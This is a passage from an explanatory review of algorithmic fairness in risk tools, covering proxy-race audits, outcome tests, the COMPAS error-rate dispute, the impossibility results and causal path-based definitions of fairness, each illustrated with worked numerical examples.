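and auditors have commonly ignored the last term. Suppose the estimates 0.14 and 0.10 each have a standard error of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.95. Ignoring the covariance gives the shift of 0.04 a standard error of about 0.042, so it looks like chance. The correct figure is about 0.0095, which makes the shift more than four standard errors from zero.

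Huang and Hooker applied their correction to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. With the usual formula, none showed a significant shift. With the corrected formula, all 34 did, and 16 of the shifts exceeded the threshold they had set for practical importance. The data describe zip codes rather than individual customers, and the measure of race is indirect, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer. They also warn that failing to find a shift does not prove there is none. They would require a firm to show that any shift lies within a tolerance fixed in advance, and would allow a result of "insufficient information."

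All these tests require knowing each person's race. When a firm or agency has no record of it, auditors often infer it from names and addresses. The most common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with data on where each racial group lives. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If 6% of a state's Black residents and 1% of its white residents live in a certain area, BISG gives someone there with that surname a 6/7, or 86%, chance of being Black. If the two percentages were reversed, the chance would be 14%.

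Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, work out how errors in inferred race affect a regression. Each inferred group includes some people from other groups, so its coefficient mixes the true ones. Suppose two groups differ by 8 points within a district and 20% of the people in each inferred group belong to the other. The measured gap is then 8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.8 points. When Xin and colleagues compared inferred race with the race North Carolina voters had reported, they found that estimates could also be too large. The errors were more common in some kinds of area than in others, and those areas differed in ways that affected insurance prices.

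This is a particular problem when the disputed variable is an address, because BISG uses the address to guess the person's race. If it used nothing else, inferred race and neighbourhood would carry the same information and no regression could separate them. BISG also uses surnames, which helps, but an auditor who relies on it to test whether neighbourhood is a proxy for race is still comparing neighbourhood with a measure partly derived from neighbourhood. If the errors only make the racial groups look more alike, the regression will also attribute some of race's predictive power to neighbourhood, and the proxy effect will look too small.

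### Looking for race in a single variable

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) measures only proxy capacity, or how well a variable reveals group membership, without considering the outcome. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, argues that overall measures such as correlation can miss small groups for whom a variable is a strong proxy. If Black people make up 95% of one small postcode in a city and about 30% of every other, postcode and race correlate only weakly across the city. But postcode still reveals the race of nearly everyone in the small one, and a flexible model could use it to treat them differently.

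Sharma's test therefore looks at the most revealing value of a variable. It classes the variable as a proxy if the group's share among people with that value reaches a threshold

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B is the strength of evidence that the auditor requires. For postcodes, it is how many times more common living in a particular postcode must be among members of the group than among everyone else. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, about 89% for one that makes up 30% and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would demand far stronger evidence for the smallest group, and so would rarely catch proxies for it.

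Sharma also proposes adjusting a variable that fails the test instead of deleting it. An algorithm uses a person's other data to alter the variable until no value reveals too much about the person's group, while trying to keep the change small. In Sharma's experiments, keeping the adjusted variable gave better predictions than removing it.

Sharma deliberately leaves out the outcome, objecting that if a proxy has to predict the target only through the group, the same variable can be a proxy in one task and not in another. A single rule is convenient for a lender with hundreds of variables to check, but it can't tell the two cities apart or show whether neighbourhood predicts arrest among people of the same race. The test assumes that revealing race is a problem whatever the variable is for. If that is false, it will also flag variables like the sickle-cell test. Sharma allows for this by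 letting auditors set B with reference to variables they already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. Auditors then have to rely on the judgement that the test was meant to make more consistent.

Several harmless-looking variables may also reveal race together when none does so alone. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, an earlier paper by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, presents a method that looks for proxies among a model's components. This method suits the problem better than checking one variable at a time.

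### What neighbourhood data add in Broward County

A designer can avoid part of the dispute by checking whether the variable is worth including. Jabri (2019) did this in *Predictive Power at What Cost?* for defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had scored with COMPAS. Jabri used court records and the census to add information about where the defendants lived to existing data on their scores, criminal histories and later arrests.

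Adding neighbourhood to models of reoffending changed the share of correct predictions by between −0.03 and +0.04 percentage points, which is between three more mistakes and four fewer per 10,000 defendants. But the models with neighbourhood data wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants and less often for white defendants. These wrong predictions also became more common for defendants who relied on a public defender, compared with those who did not.

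The COMPAS scores showed a similar imbalance. Neighbourhood accounted for 3.7% to 6.7% of the variation in scores that Jabri's models explained, but for 19.2% to 23.9% of the gap between the average Black and white scores. The company that makes COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so this doesn't prove that the tool uses addresses. The COMPAS questionnaire covers crime in the defendant's neighbourhood and whether friends belong to gangs, and Jabri's neighbourhood measure may reflect those answers. Jabri's models left about a third of the variation in scores unexplained.

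The accuracy figures are the stronger evidence against neighbourhood data, and they are consistent with the small gains in the Dutch and Ohio tools. If a variable adds almost nothing to accuracy and widens the racial gap, there is little reason to use it, wherever the correlation comes from. However, the share of correct predictions is a coarse measure, and a variable can improve the ranking of defendants without moving many of them across the line between "will reoffend" and "won't". Jabri also measured reoffending by arrest. Neighbourhood may add little to a forecast of arrests because past arrests already reflect local patrols, but it could still help a model that estimates unrecorded crime.

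### Do searches find contraband equally often?

An outcome test examines people's decisions, such as a police officer's decision to search a car, whereas the tests above examine tools and data. If searches of Black drivers turn up drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion. An advantage of this test is that it does not depend on arrest records, because the search itself shows whether the driver had contraband.

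The outcome test is meant to detect only taste-based discrimination. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets out the usual distinction in economics between this and statistical discrimination. Taste-based discrimination comes from the decision-maker's preferences, as when an employer dislikes hiring Black workers who are just as productive as white ones. In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker has no such dislike but uses group membership as a sign of something else. An officer who counts race as evidence, and is right about how much it predicts, can pass the test, so a pass does not show that race played no part in the search.

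Even a failure can be misleading, because the test compares the average search, whereas bias concerns the least suspicious person an officer would still search. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose officers can sort drivers by appearance and behaviour into those with a 10%, 30% or 70% chance of carrying contraband. The table shows how many drivers of each kind they search.

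| | 10% chance | 30% chance | 70% chance | Searches that find contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard: white drivers | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Same standard: Black drivers | 0 | 300 | 100 | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Lower standard for Black drivers: white drivers | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Lower standard for Black drivers: Black drivers | 100 | 0 | 200 | 150 of 300 (50%) |

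In the first two rows, officers search every driver with at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband. They treat both groups alike, but the test suggests bias against Black drivers because more of the Black drivers they search are only moderately suspicious. In the last two rows, officers search Black drivers with a 10% chance of carrying contraband but not white drivers with the same chance. This is plainly biased, but the test doesn't detect it because many of the other Black drivers they search are highly suspicious.

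The test works if average searches succeed about as often as borderline ones. That could happen if drivers who expect more searches carry contraband less often, until searches of every kind of driver succeed equally often. This is a strong assumption about how well drivers know their chances of being searched. Another approach is possible for bail, because many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Defendants whom a lenient judge releases and a strict one would jail are close to the borderline, so researchers can compare their outcomes by race. This requires judges to rank defendants in roughly the same way and differ mainly in how strict they are.

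A rule applied without prejudice can also produce unequal success rates if a sign of guilt is informative for only some groups. Ayres, whom Jabri quotes, points out that a decision-maker who refuses to treat the races differently may then cause the disparity that an outcome test detects. For example, officers who treat nervousness as suspicious in everyone will search many innocent people from a group with good reason to be nervous around police.

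### Comparing people with equal risk

Another approach compares decisions about people who are equally risky. An ordinary regression of, say, detention on race usually controls for everything else in the file. If the file includes the address, controlling for it can hide the effect being studied.

In the city described earlier, three-quarters of group B live in East and three-quarters of group A live in West. Suppose that everyone has a 20% risk of offending, but judges detain 40% of defendants from East and 20% from West. They then detain 35% of group B and 25% of group A. A regression that controls for district shows no racial gap, because judges treat both groups alike within each district. Yet group B's detention rate is 10 percentage points higher, even though its members are no more likely to offend.

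A risk-adjusted regression avoids this by controlling only for risk. The researcher first uses all the available information to estimate each person's chance of offending, then compares detention rates across races among people with the same estimated chance. Here it would show the full 10-point gap. If people in East really were riskier, the measured gap would shrink by the amount their risk explained. In principle, the method makes the distinction needed to settle the dispute about neighbourhood.

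The method assumes that the researcher can measure risk. Suppose the researcher uses arrests, and police catch 60% of offenders in East and 30% in West. The estimated risk is then 12% in East and 6% in West. People with equal estimated risk all live in the same district, so the racial gap disappears again, and biased policing makes the judges look fair. The method can also err in the other direction if judges see real signs of danger that the data lack. If these signs are more common in one group, the method will show discrimination where there is none.

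### Direct and systemic discrimination

The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas divide total discrimination into a direct and a systemic part. Here, total discrimination is the gap in treatment between people of different races who are equally likely to offend. The direct part is the gap that remains when their files are also the same. The systemic part comes from differences between the files of equally risky people, which can arise when police record more of one group's offences.

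In the city above, the judges' direct discrimination is zero and their systemic discrimination is 10 points. If their detention rate were also 5 points higher for group B than for group A within the same district, direct discrimination would be 5 points and total discrimination 15. A decision-maker who ignores race can therefore still discriminate in total. Onuchic relates this to what sociologists call institutional discrimination, which can result from an organisation's rules without anyone being prejudiced.

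The direct part is easier to measure, because a researcher can show decision-makers files that differ only in race. Estimating the total requires a measure of true risk, so it has the same weakness as risk-adjusted regression.

Cross and Buccola (2024), in *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?*, go further and split the systemic part into channels such as education and income. They use the order in which things happen to a person. Each variable gets credit for everything it predicts about later ones, so an early variable absorbs whatever it shares with the rest. Applied to the regression at the start of this section, with race first, the method gives race

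0.08 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.13

which equals the whole gap between the two groups' arrest rates of 7.5% and 20.5%. Ordinary regression gives race only 0.08. If neighbourhood came first instead, it would get 0.14 and race 0.08.

The method separates the channels by assuming that the order is right and that no unmeasured factor affects both the earlier and the later variables. Race comes before a person's address, but a district may have had its crime rate and its patrols before that person was born. Income and where people live affect each other. Cross and Buccola can treat such variables as a group, but the method then does not use time order to divide the credit between them. The arrest records are the same under every ordering, so a researcher has to choose one based on knowledge of how people came to live where they do.

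## Group fairness measures when base rates differ

Most public disputes about biased risk tools have relied on simpler comparisons than these. An auditor uses a tool's predictions, the arrests that followed and each person's race to check whether the tool's results are equal across groups. "Equal" can be defined in several ways, which Mayson illustrates with two groups of ten people. In group 1, a tool predicts four rearrests, is right about two and misses one other rearrest. In group 2, it predicts two, is right about one and misses one other.

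| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Selection rate: people with a prediction of rearrest | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Precision: predictions of rearrest that are right | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| False-positive rate | 2 of 7 (29%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| False-negative rate: rearrests that the tool misses | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

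The tool is far from meeting the standard of equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, which requires it to predict rearrest for the same share of each group.

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in every group. For a tool that answers only yes or no, the equivalent requirement is that each answer be right equally often in every group. Here, predictions of rearrest are right half the time in both groups, but predictions of no rearrest are right 83% of the time in group 1 and 88% in group 2.

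The equal error rates criterion compares predictions for people who had the same outcome. Among people whom police did not rearrest, members of group 1 were more than twice as likely to have been predicted to be rearrested.

### Why the false-positive rates differ

Let p be a group's base rate of rearrest, v the tool's precision and t its detection rate, the share of rearrests that it predicts. In a group of N people there are pN rearrests, and the tool correctly predicts tpN of them. For every correct prediction of rearrest it makes (1−v)/v wrong ones, so it makes tpN × (1−v)/v wrong ones in all. Dividing by the (1−p)N people whom police do not rearrest gives

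false-positive rate = t × p/(1−p) × (1−v)/v

For group 1, the false-positive rate is 2/3 × 3/7 × 1 = 2/7, or 29%. For group 2, it is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/8, or 12.5%. Part of the gap comes from the tool's higher detection rate in group 1, but most comes from the difference in base rates. If the tool had detected half the rearrests in each group, the false-positive rates would still have been 21% and 12.5%.

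If two groups have the same t and the same v but different base rates, only the middle factor differs, so their false-positive rates must differ too, unless the tool never wrongly predicts a rearrest or never correctly predicts one. Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of this kind in 2017.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Suppose that of the people with a score of 30%, police rearrest 30%, and so on for every score and group. Each group's average score then equals its base rate. If a is the average score of the people whom police rearrest and b the average score of the others, then pa + (1−p)b = p, which rearranges to

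b/(1−a) = p/(1−p)

Two groups with the same a and the same b must therefore have the same p, unless the tool predicts perfectly.

The conflict can be large in practice. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, used a tool that predicted new arrests for domestic violence. The base rate was 11% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants. By Mayson's account, when the tool's predictions of no rearrest were equally reliable for both groups, it missed 49% of rearrests among Black defendants and 93% among white defendants.

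### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS that called the tool "biased against blacks". Its reporters compared the scores of defendants in Broward County with their arrests over the next two years, and found that the tool's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low risk.

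Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races. Police rearrested about 60% of defendants with that rating, whether they were Black or white. On a separate scale for violent offences, the figure was about 20%.

Both sides' figures were correct, and the formula shows how both can be true. If high-risk ratings were right 60% of the time for each race, ProPublica's error rates imply that police rearrested about half the Black defendants and 40% of the white ones. With base rates that different, Northpointe could not have equalised both of ProPublica's error rates across races while keeping its own measure equal. The argument in 2016 was about which measure mattered, and researchers have since reanalysed the data with causal methods.

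### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that both measures are poor guides. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race if it helps, and apply one threshold to everyone.

Their argument compares the costs and benefits of detention. Suppose detaining a defendant costs society c, preventing a violent crime is worth b, and a defendant has a chance r of committing one if released. Detention then has an expected benefit of rb, so it is worthwhile when r is at least c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should set the threshold at 25%. Race is not part of this calculation, so anyone who sets a lower threshold for one race will detain some people whose risk does not justify it.

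A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates because of infra-marginality, which also affects outcome tests. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, and a larger share of Black defendants had an estimated risk above 25%. The least harmful way to equalise the false-positive rates would be a threshold of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but its argument only makes sense in this order.) The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

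Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this hurts both groups, because judges would detain white defendants too readily and Black communities would suffer most of the crimes committed by the higher-risk Black defendants whom judges released. According to Mayson, an earlier paper, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), estimated that equalising false-positive rates in Broward without detaining more people would have raised violent crime by 7%, and that 17% of the people detained would have been low-risk.

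A false-positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. Suppose judges detain 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, a rate of 25%. Prosecutors then start charging people with minor drug offences, which brings another 100 low-risk Black defendants to court, and judges release them all. The rate drops to 20% only because more people face charges.

Making the tool worse can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel grouped low-risk and high-risk Black defendants in Broward together and gave each defendant the group's average score, using larger and larger groups. The false-positive rate for Black defendants fell to the rate for white defendants only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance.

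Calibration is also a weak safeguard. In their example, a bank that judges applicants only by zip code can have calibrated scores if Black and white people in the same zip code default at the same rate. It can still turn away Black applicants with good incomes and credit histories because their neighbours default. The same could happen in East. If half its residents had a 10% risk of offending and half had a 50% risk, a tool that used only addresses would give them all a score of 30%. With a detention threshold of 25%, judges would detain every low-risk defendant who lived there.

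The case for a single threshold assumes that detention does the same amount of harm whoever the defendant is. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this may be false, such as when the defendant is a single parent. They also cite the legal scholar Aziz Huq for the possibility that detaining Black defendants does more social harm than detaining white ones. If it does, the threshold for Black defendants would be higher under their own calculation.

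### The case for equal error rates

The best argument for equal error rates starts from the fact that detaining people who would not have committed a crime takes away their freedom without preventing any crime. Among people in Broward whom police did not rearrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. White defendants with the same risk got the same rating, which explains the disparity, but these Black defendants still bear more of the system's mistakes.

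Mayson calls it "nonsensical" to base risk scores on outcomes, since nobody knows the outcome when the tool makes its prediction, and nobody could know it if chance plays a part in people's lives. She adds that a high-risk rating isn't necessarily an error when the person stays out of trouble, because four in ten people with a 60% risk will do so.

This is a good objection to scoring individuals by their future conduct, but supporters of equal error rates don't have to propose that. Juries don't know who is innocent either, but if courts convicted innocent Black defendants twice as often as innocent white ones, people would rightly complain, even if every jury had applied the same standard of proof. Equal error rates can likewise be used to judge the whole system. The comparison is imperfect because a trial concerns a past crime, whose facts are already settled, rather than a future one.

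Even so, the argument doesn't show that judges should use a different threshold for each race. It may be a better reason to detain fewer people of any race, or to look for better predictors. Some supporters expect a requirement to equalise false-positive rates to improve prediction, because it gives designers an incentive to collect better information about the group with more errors. Better information would not have been enough to equalise the rates in Broward, where Corbett-Davies and Goel's model ranked Black defendants about as accurately as white ones and the false-positive rates still differed.

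### The cause of the gap is not in the data

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute calculated their measures from the tool's ratings, the arrests and the defendants' race. These data don't show why police rearrested more people in one group.

Two different situations could produce the same auditor's table for Mayson's two groups of ten. In the first, three people in group 1 and two in group 2 committed a crime, and police caught them all. In the second, three people in each group committed a crime, but police missed one of those in group 2. In that case the groups offended equally, and the figures for group 2 are wrong if they are meant to describe crime. If the tool had cleared the offender whom police missed, it failed to detect two of three offenders in group 2, rather than the one of two shown in the table. If it had predicted that person's rearrest, its only "false positive" in group 2 was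 a correct prediction of crime.

Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues, whom Mayson quotes, make the same point about COMPAS. Neither ProPublica's methods nor Northpointe's can measure how biased the underlying records are. Northpointe's 60% describes the chance of arrest, and ProPublica's false positives may include people who committed crimes without getting caught.

The argument for a single threshold has the same weakness when the risk estimates come from arrests. Suppose police catch 60% of offenders in East and 30% in West, and a judge detains anyone with at least a 25% chance of arrest. That threshold means a 42% chance of offending in East and an 83% chance in West. To detain everyone with at least a 40% chance of *offending*, the judge would need an arrest threshold of 24% in East and 12% in West. So applying one standard for offending can require different thresholds for arrest. But those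 thresholds depend on how often police catch offenders, and equalising the false-positive rates would produce them only by coincidence.

Corbett-Davies and Goel say their argument requires accurate labels. They recommend predicting arrests for violence, which they consider less biased than drug arrests. They think the gap between 21% and 12% in Broward suggests a real difference in offending. Victims' descriptions of offenders make that plausible nationally, but the Broward data alone could not establish it.

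### Berk's juvenile-justice exercise

The loss of accuracy from equalizing selection rates is equally hard to interpret without knowing what the labels measure. Berk (2019), in *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments*, tested several definitions of fairness on records of young offenders. According to Mayson, police rearrested about 140 of every 1,000 Black juveniles and 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles for violent crimes. When Berk adjusted the data so that the algorithm predicted violent rearrests at the same rate for both races, it missed 98% of the rearrests of Black juveniles and 92% of those of white juveniles.

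That is about 137 missed rearrests per 1,000 Black juveniles and 37 per 1,000 white juveniles. If the arrest labels match the violent crimes committed, predictions with equal selection rates missed nearly all of these crimes, and by Mayson's reasoning most of the victims would be Black.

Equal error rates would not necessarily prevent this. Mayson keeps the same base rates but supposes that the tool has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 80% for both races. It would then make 198 errors per 1,000 Black juveniles, 112 of them missed rearrests, and 128 errors per 1,000 white juveniles, 32 of them missed rearrests.

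Suppose instead that the labels are badly distorted. In an extreme case, 140 of every 1,000 white juveniles also committed a violent crime, but police arrested only 40 of them. Equal selection rates would then match the equal rates of offending, and the algorithm might have missed as many white offenders as Black ones. The apparent extra harm to Black victims would come from the records, which omit 100 white offenders per 1,000. The algorithm would still predict arrests very badly, but nobody could tell from the data how well it predicted crime.

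Equalising selection rates does not always produce the figures of 92% and 98%, even if the labels are sound. Another of Berk's versions also equalised selection rates, but it missed 40% of the rearrests of white juveniles and 50% of those of Black juveniles. Its false-positive rate was 9% for white juveniles and 4% for Black juveniles. Berk thinks that statisticians can describe such tradeoffs but that choosing among them is a matter for law and politics. Whoever chooses will also have to decide how far to trust the arrest records.

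## Causal methods that sort permitted from forbidden paths

The measures in the COMPAS dispute compare a tool's results across races without asking how the differences arose. Causal methods start with that question. A researcher draws a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another, then judges a score by the paths through which race reaches it. For a tool built on arrest records, a simple diagram has two paths:

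- race → neighbourhood → behaviour → arrest → score
- race → neighbourhood → policing → arrest → score

Race affects where people live because housing is segregated. Conditions in a neighbourhood then affect how often its residents offend, which is the path through behaviour. Police also watch some neighbourhoods more closely and catch more of the offenders there, which is the path through policing.

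The diagram is a set of assumptions and leaves out a good deal. If officers treat two people on the same street differently because of race, it needs an arrow directly from race to policing. If arrests attract more patrols, it needs separate entries for each year, because these diagrams do not allow loops.

Both paths can operate in the two-district town. Suppose again that one racial group lives in West and the other in East. In West, 10% of residents offend and police catch 30% of them, while in East 20% offend and police catch 60%. The arrest rates are therefore 3% and 12%, and a tool that learns from them will give East's residents higher risk scores. East's arrest rate would be 6% if it had either West's policing or West's rate of offending. Each path alone therefore adds 3 points to West's rate, and the other 3 points of the 9-point gap appear only when both paths operate together.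 Policing accounts for 3 points of the gap if the comparison uses West's rate of offending, and 6 if it uses East's.

### Changing a person's race

A prediction is fair to someone, according to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a person in group a with recorded facts x, they require that

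Pr(R(a) = r | x, a) = Pr(R(b) = r | x, a)

for every possible score r. Here R(a) is the person's actual score and R(b) is the score the same person would have received as a member of group b.

Suppose that belonging to group B adds two arrests to a person's record, by whatever path, and that everything else about the person adds a number U. A man in group B has five arrests, so a researcher infers that his U is 3. If he had belonged to group A, he would have three arrests. A tool that counts arrests would then give him a lower score, so it is not counterfactually fair. A tool that scores people by U would be counterfactually fair, but calculating his U requires knowing his race.

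In the diagram, race affects everything that comes after it, so counterfactual fairness forbids both paths. It would forbid using even a perfect record of who commits crimes. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence for lending. If race affects whether people default, for instance because prejudiced employers turn them away, then the bank may not base its decision even on whether a borrower will default. The rule applies in the same way whether arrests reflect behaviour or policing, so someone who accepts it does not need to separate the two.

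Using the same approach to explain a racial gap is riskier, because the explanation may be built into the model's assumptions. Kusner and colleagues illustrate their method with 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. Police arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. The researchers model arrests as depending on race and on an unobserved trait, "Criminality", which they assume is independent of race, so the model attributes the entire average difference in arrests to race. They do not claim a solid theoretical basis for this model. A model in which neighbourhood conditions affect criminality could fit the same records and lead to a different conclusion.

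Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the definition adds little to the much simpler requirement of equal selection rates. They show that a counterfactually fair algorithm also meets that requirement, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that meets it counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues had claimed only that the two coincide under certain conditions. If Rosenblatt and Witter are right, a counterfactually fair tool can miss as many violent rearrests as the tools with equal selection rates did in Berk's juvenile-justice exercise.

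### Resolving variables and proxies

Few people would forbid every path. At the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls department choice a resolving variable, meaning one that gender or race influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Under what the paper calls the sceptical viewpoint, every path from race to the score is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. If we count behaviour as resolving, the path through behaviour is acceptable and the path through policing is not, but both are acceptable if we count neighbourhood as resolving.

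Kilbertus and colleagues use "proxy" for any consequence of race that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The analyst rules out both paths in the diagram by labelling neighbourhood a proxy, but only one by labelling policing a proxy.

They also show how to remove a proxy's influence. Let X be a person's number of past arrests, P the neighbourhood (1 for East, 0 for West) and S the person's race, and suppose that

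X = αS + βP + N

where N covers everything else. A score proportional to X − βP no longer depends on neighbourhood. If living in East adds two arrests to a person's record, the tool subtracts two from each East resident's count. Deleting the address would leave this effect in the count. But β is hard to estimate, since race may affect both where people live and how many arrests they have. The subtraction also removes any effect that neighbourhood has on behaviour.

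An analyst cannot tell from arrest records alone whether a tool passes the sceptical test, even after choosing the resolving variables. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two sets of equations that produce identical data. In one, the best forecast uses only a resolving variable, X₁. In the other, it adds race (S) to a different variable, X₂. Because X₁ = S + X₂ in both, the two forecasts are always equal, but only the second uses race directly. The proof relies on an exact coincidence of a kind that researchers often assume does not occur, though Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such coincidences arise naturally when someone designs a predictor.

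### Effects along chosen paths

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as the effect of race along paths that we disallow. To measure the effect along one path, they change race on that path and keep it fixed on the others. In the town, West's actual arrest rate is 3%. With East's policing and West's own offending, it would be 6%, so the effect through policing is 3 percentage points. They then make predictions in a hypothetical "fair world" that resembles the real data as closely as possible but has little or no disallowed effect.

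If we allow the path through behaviour but not the one through policing, East's score should be the arrest rate it would have with West's policing, which is 6%. That is twice West's score, and East has twice as many offenders. But we could calculate it only because we had stipulated the rates of offending. Each row below produces the same arrest rates of 3% in West and 12% in East.

| West: offend × caught | East: offend × caught | Score for East with West's policing |
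|---|---|---|
| 20% × 15% | 20% × 60% | 3% |
| 10% × 30% | 20% × 60% | 6% |
| 10% × 30% | 40% × 30% | 12% |

Every row uses the same diagram, arrest records and moral choice, yet East's score ranges from one to four times West's. Nabi and Shpitser insist that nobody can remove the effect along a path without further assumptions when the data do not determine that effect. For predicting recidivism, they would rather wait for a better method than apply an improper correction that preserves discrimination.

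### Choosing the permitted paths

Nabi and Shpitser call the question of which paths count as discriminatory a "domain specific issue". An employer may reasonably give a fitness test to builders but not to accountants, so a path from gender through the test to hiring is acceptable for the first job but not the second. The arrows are the same in both cases, but only the builder's job requires fitness.

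A court could use necessity in the same way. Marking behaviour as necessary is easy to defend if the court's purpose is to prevent crime. Marking neighbourhood as necessary is harder, given how little it improved forecasts in Ohio and Broward County. With 10% of West and 20% of East offending, the choices have these results:

| Choice | Permitted paths | Scores in West and East |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Neither | Equal on average |
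| Neighbourhood is a proxy | Neither | Equal on average |
| Behaviour is resolving or necessary, policing is not | Behaviour | 3% and 6% |
| Neighbourhood is resolving or necessary | Both | 3% and 12% |

Kusner and colleagues offer a path-dependent version of their definition, and in the Berkeley case they accept the effect of course choice because they regard it as under the applicant's control. Someone who thinks that people freely choose where to live could use the same argument to defend accepting the effect of neighbourhood. A person who thinks that segregation leaves them little choice would reject that argument, even if the two agreed on every arrow in the causal diagram.

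Later methods also leave their users to decide what is unfair. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) calls the question of which paths are unfair "out of scope", though its methods let people compare the results of different answers. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) transforms real data into data from an imagined world without the group differences that someone has deemed unjust.

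Research on health disparities makes this value judgement explicit. In *The Target Study*, Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2022) separate allowable covariates from the rest. Allowable covariates are the factors that, on moral arguments, should determine who gets a good such as medical treatment. A doctor deciding whether to intensify treatment for high blood pressure may legitimately consider a patient's clinical need, but not their socio-economic status. The researcher selects Black and white patients with the same distribution of clinical need and counts any remaining difference in treatment as a disparity, including the part that comes from socio-economic status.

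If only behaviour is allowable in the town, we compare offenders across the two groups. Police arrest 30% of offenders in one group and 60% in the other, a disparity of 30 percentage points. If neighbourhood is allowable too, and some members of each group live in each district, we compare offenders within a district. The disparity then disappears, because in the diagram race affects arrest only through neighbourhood. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether where someone lives is a legitimate reason for a higher chance of arrest.

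### A causal study of COMPAS

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai try to measure the effect of race in ProPublica's COMPAS data. They compare Black people with others who are alike in the recorded characteristics. One method gives less weight to young Black people, for example, until the groups have the same mix of ages. Another matches similar people and discards the rest. A third, a causal forest, repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares people within each set. The estimated gaps range from 12.42% to 19.01%, and they conclude that race causes higher scores.

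The paper is not entirely clear about what these percentages measure. One passage describes them as the gap in recidivism rates between otherwise similar Black and white people, but according to the appendices, the outcome is the COMPAS score and the comparison group is everyone who is not Black. The paper also reports controlling for criminal history, socio-economic status and location. Its list of variables includes age, sex, marital status and custody status, but not past arrests, income or neighbourhood.

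Unmeasured differences in circumstances could therefore produce the whole gap. Suppose a tool ignores race and adds 0.3 to a person's score for each past arrest. If Black people average half an arrest more than others of the same age, sex and marital status, a comparison that doesn't adjust for arrests will show a gap of 0.15, or 15% on the study's scale. Those extra arrests could come from differences in offending, policing or both. The same problem arises if the outcome is recorded recidivism.

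Leaving out past arrests would make sense if the aim were to estimate the effect of race along every path, because the arrests lie on those paths. But that estimate would include the path through behaviour, so it could not show that biased policing explains the gap. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that their range is similar to an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention from another study, and call this a strong indication that bias in arrests is responsible. But the two figures measure different outcomes, so their similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause.

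They also report that a model can enlarge the gap. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the original scores, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a standard model trained on the data. They attribute the increase to training on a biased outcome, but it can also happen with perfect data. Suppose 60% of people in one group and 40% in another commit a crime. If a model's only input is each person's group, its most accurate yes-or-no predictions are "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second.

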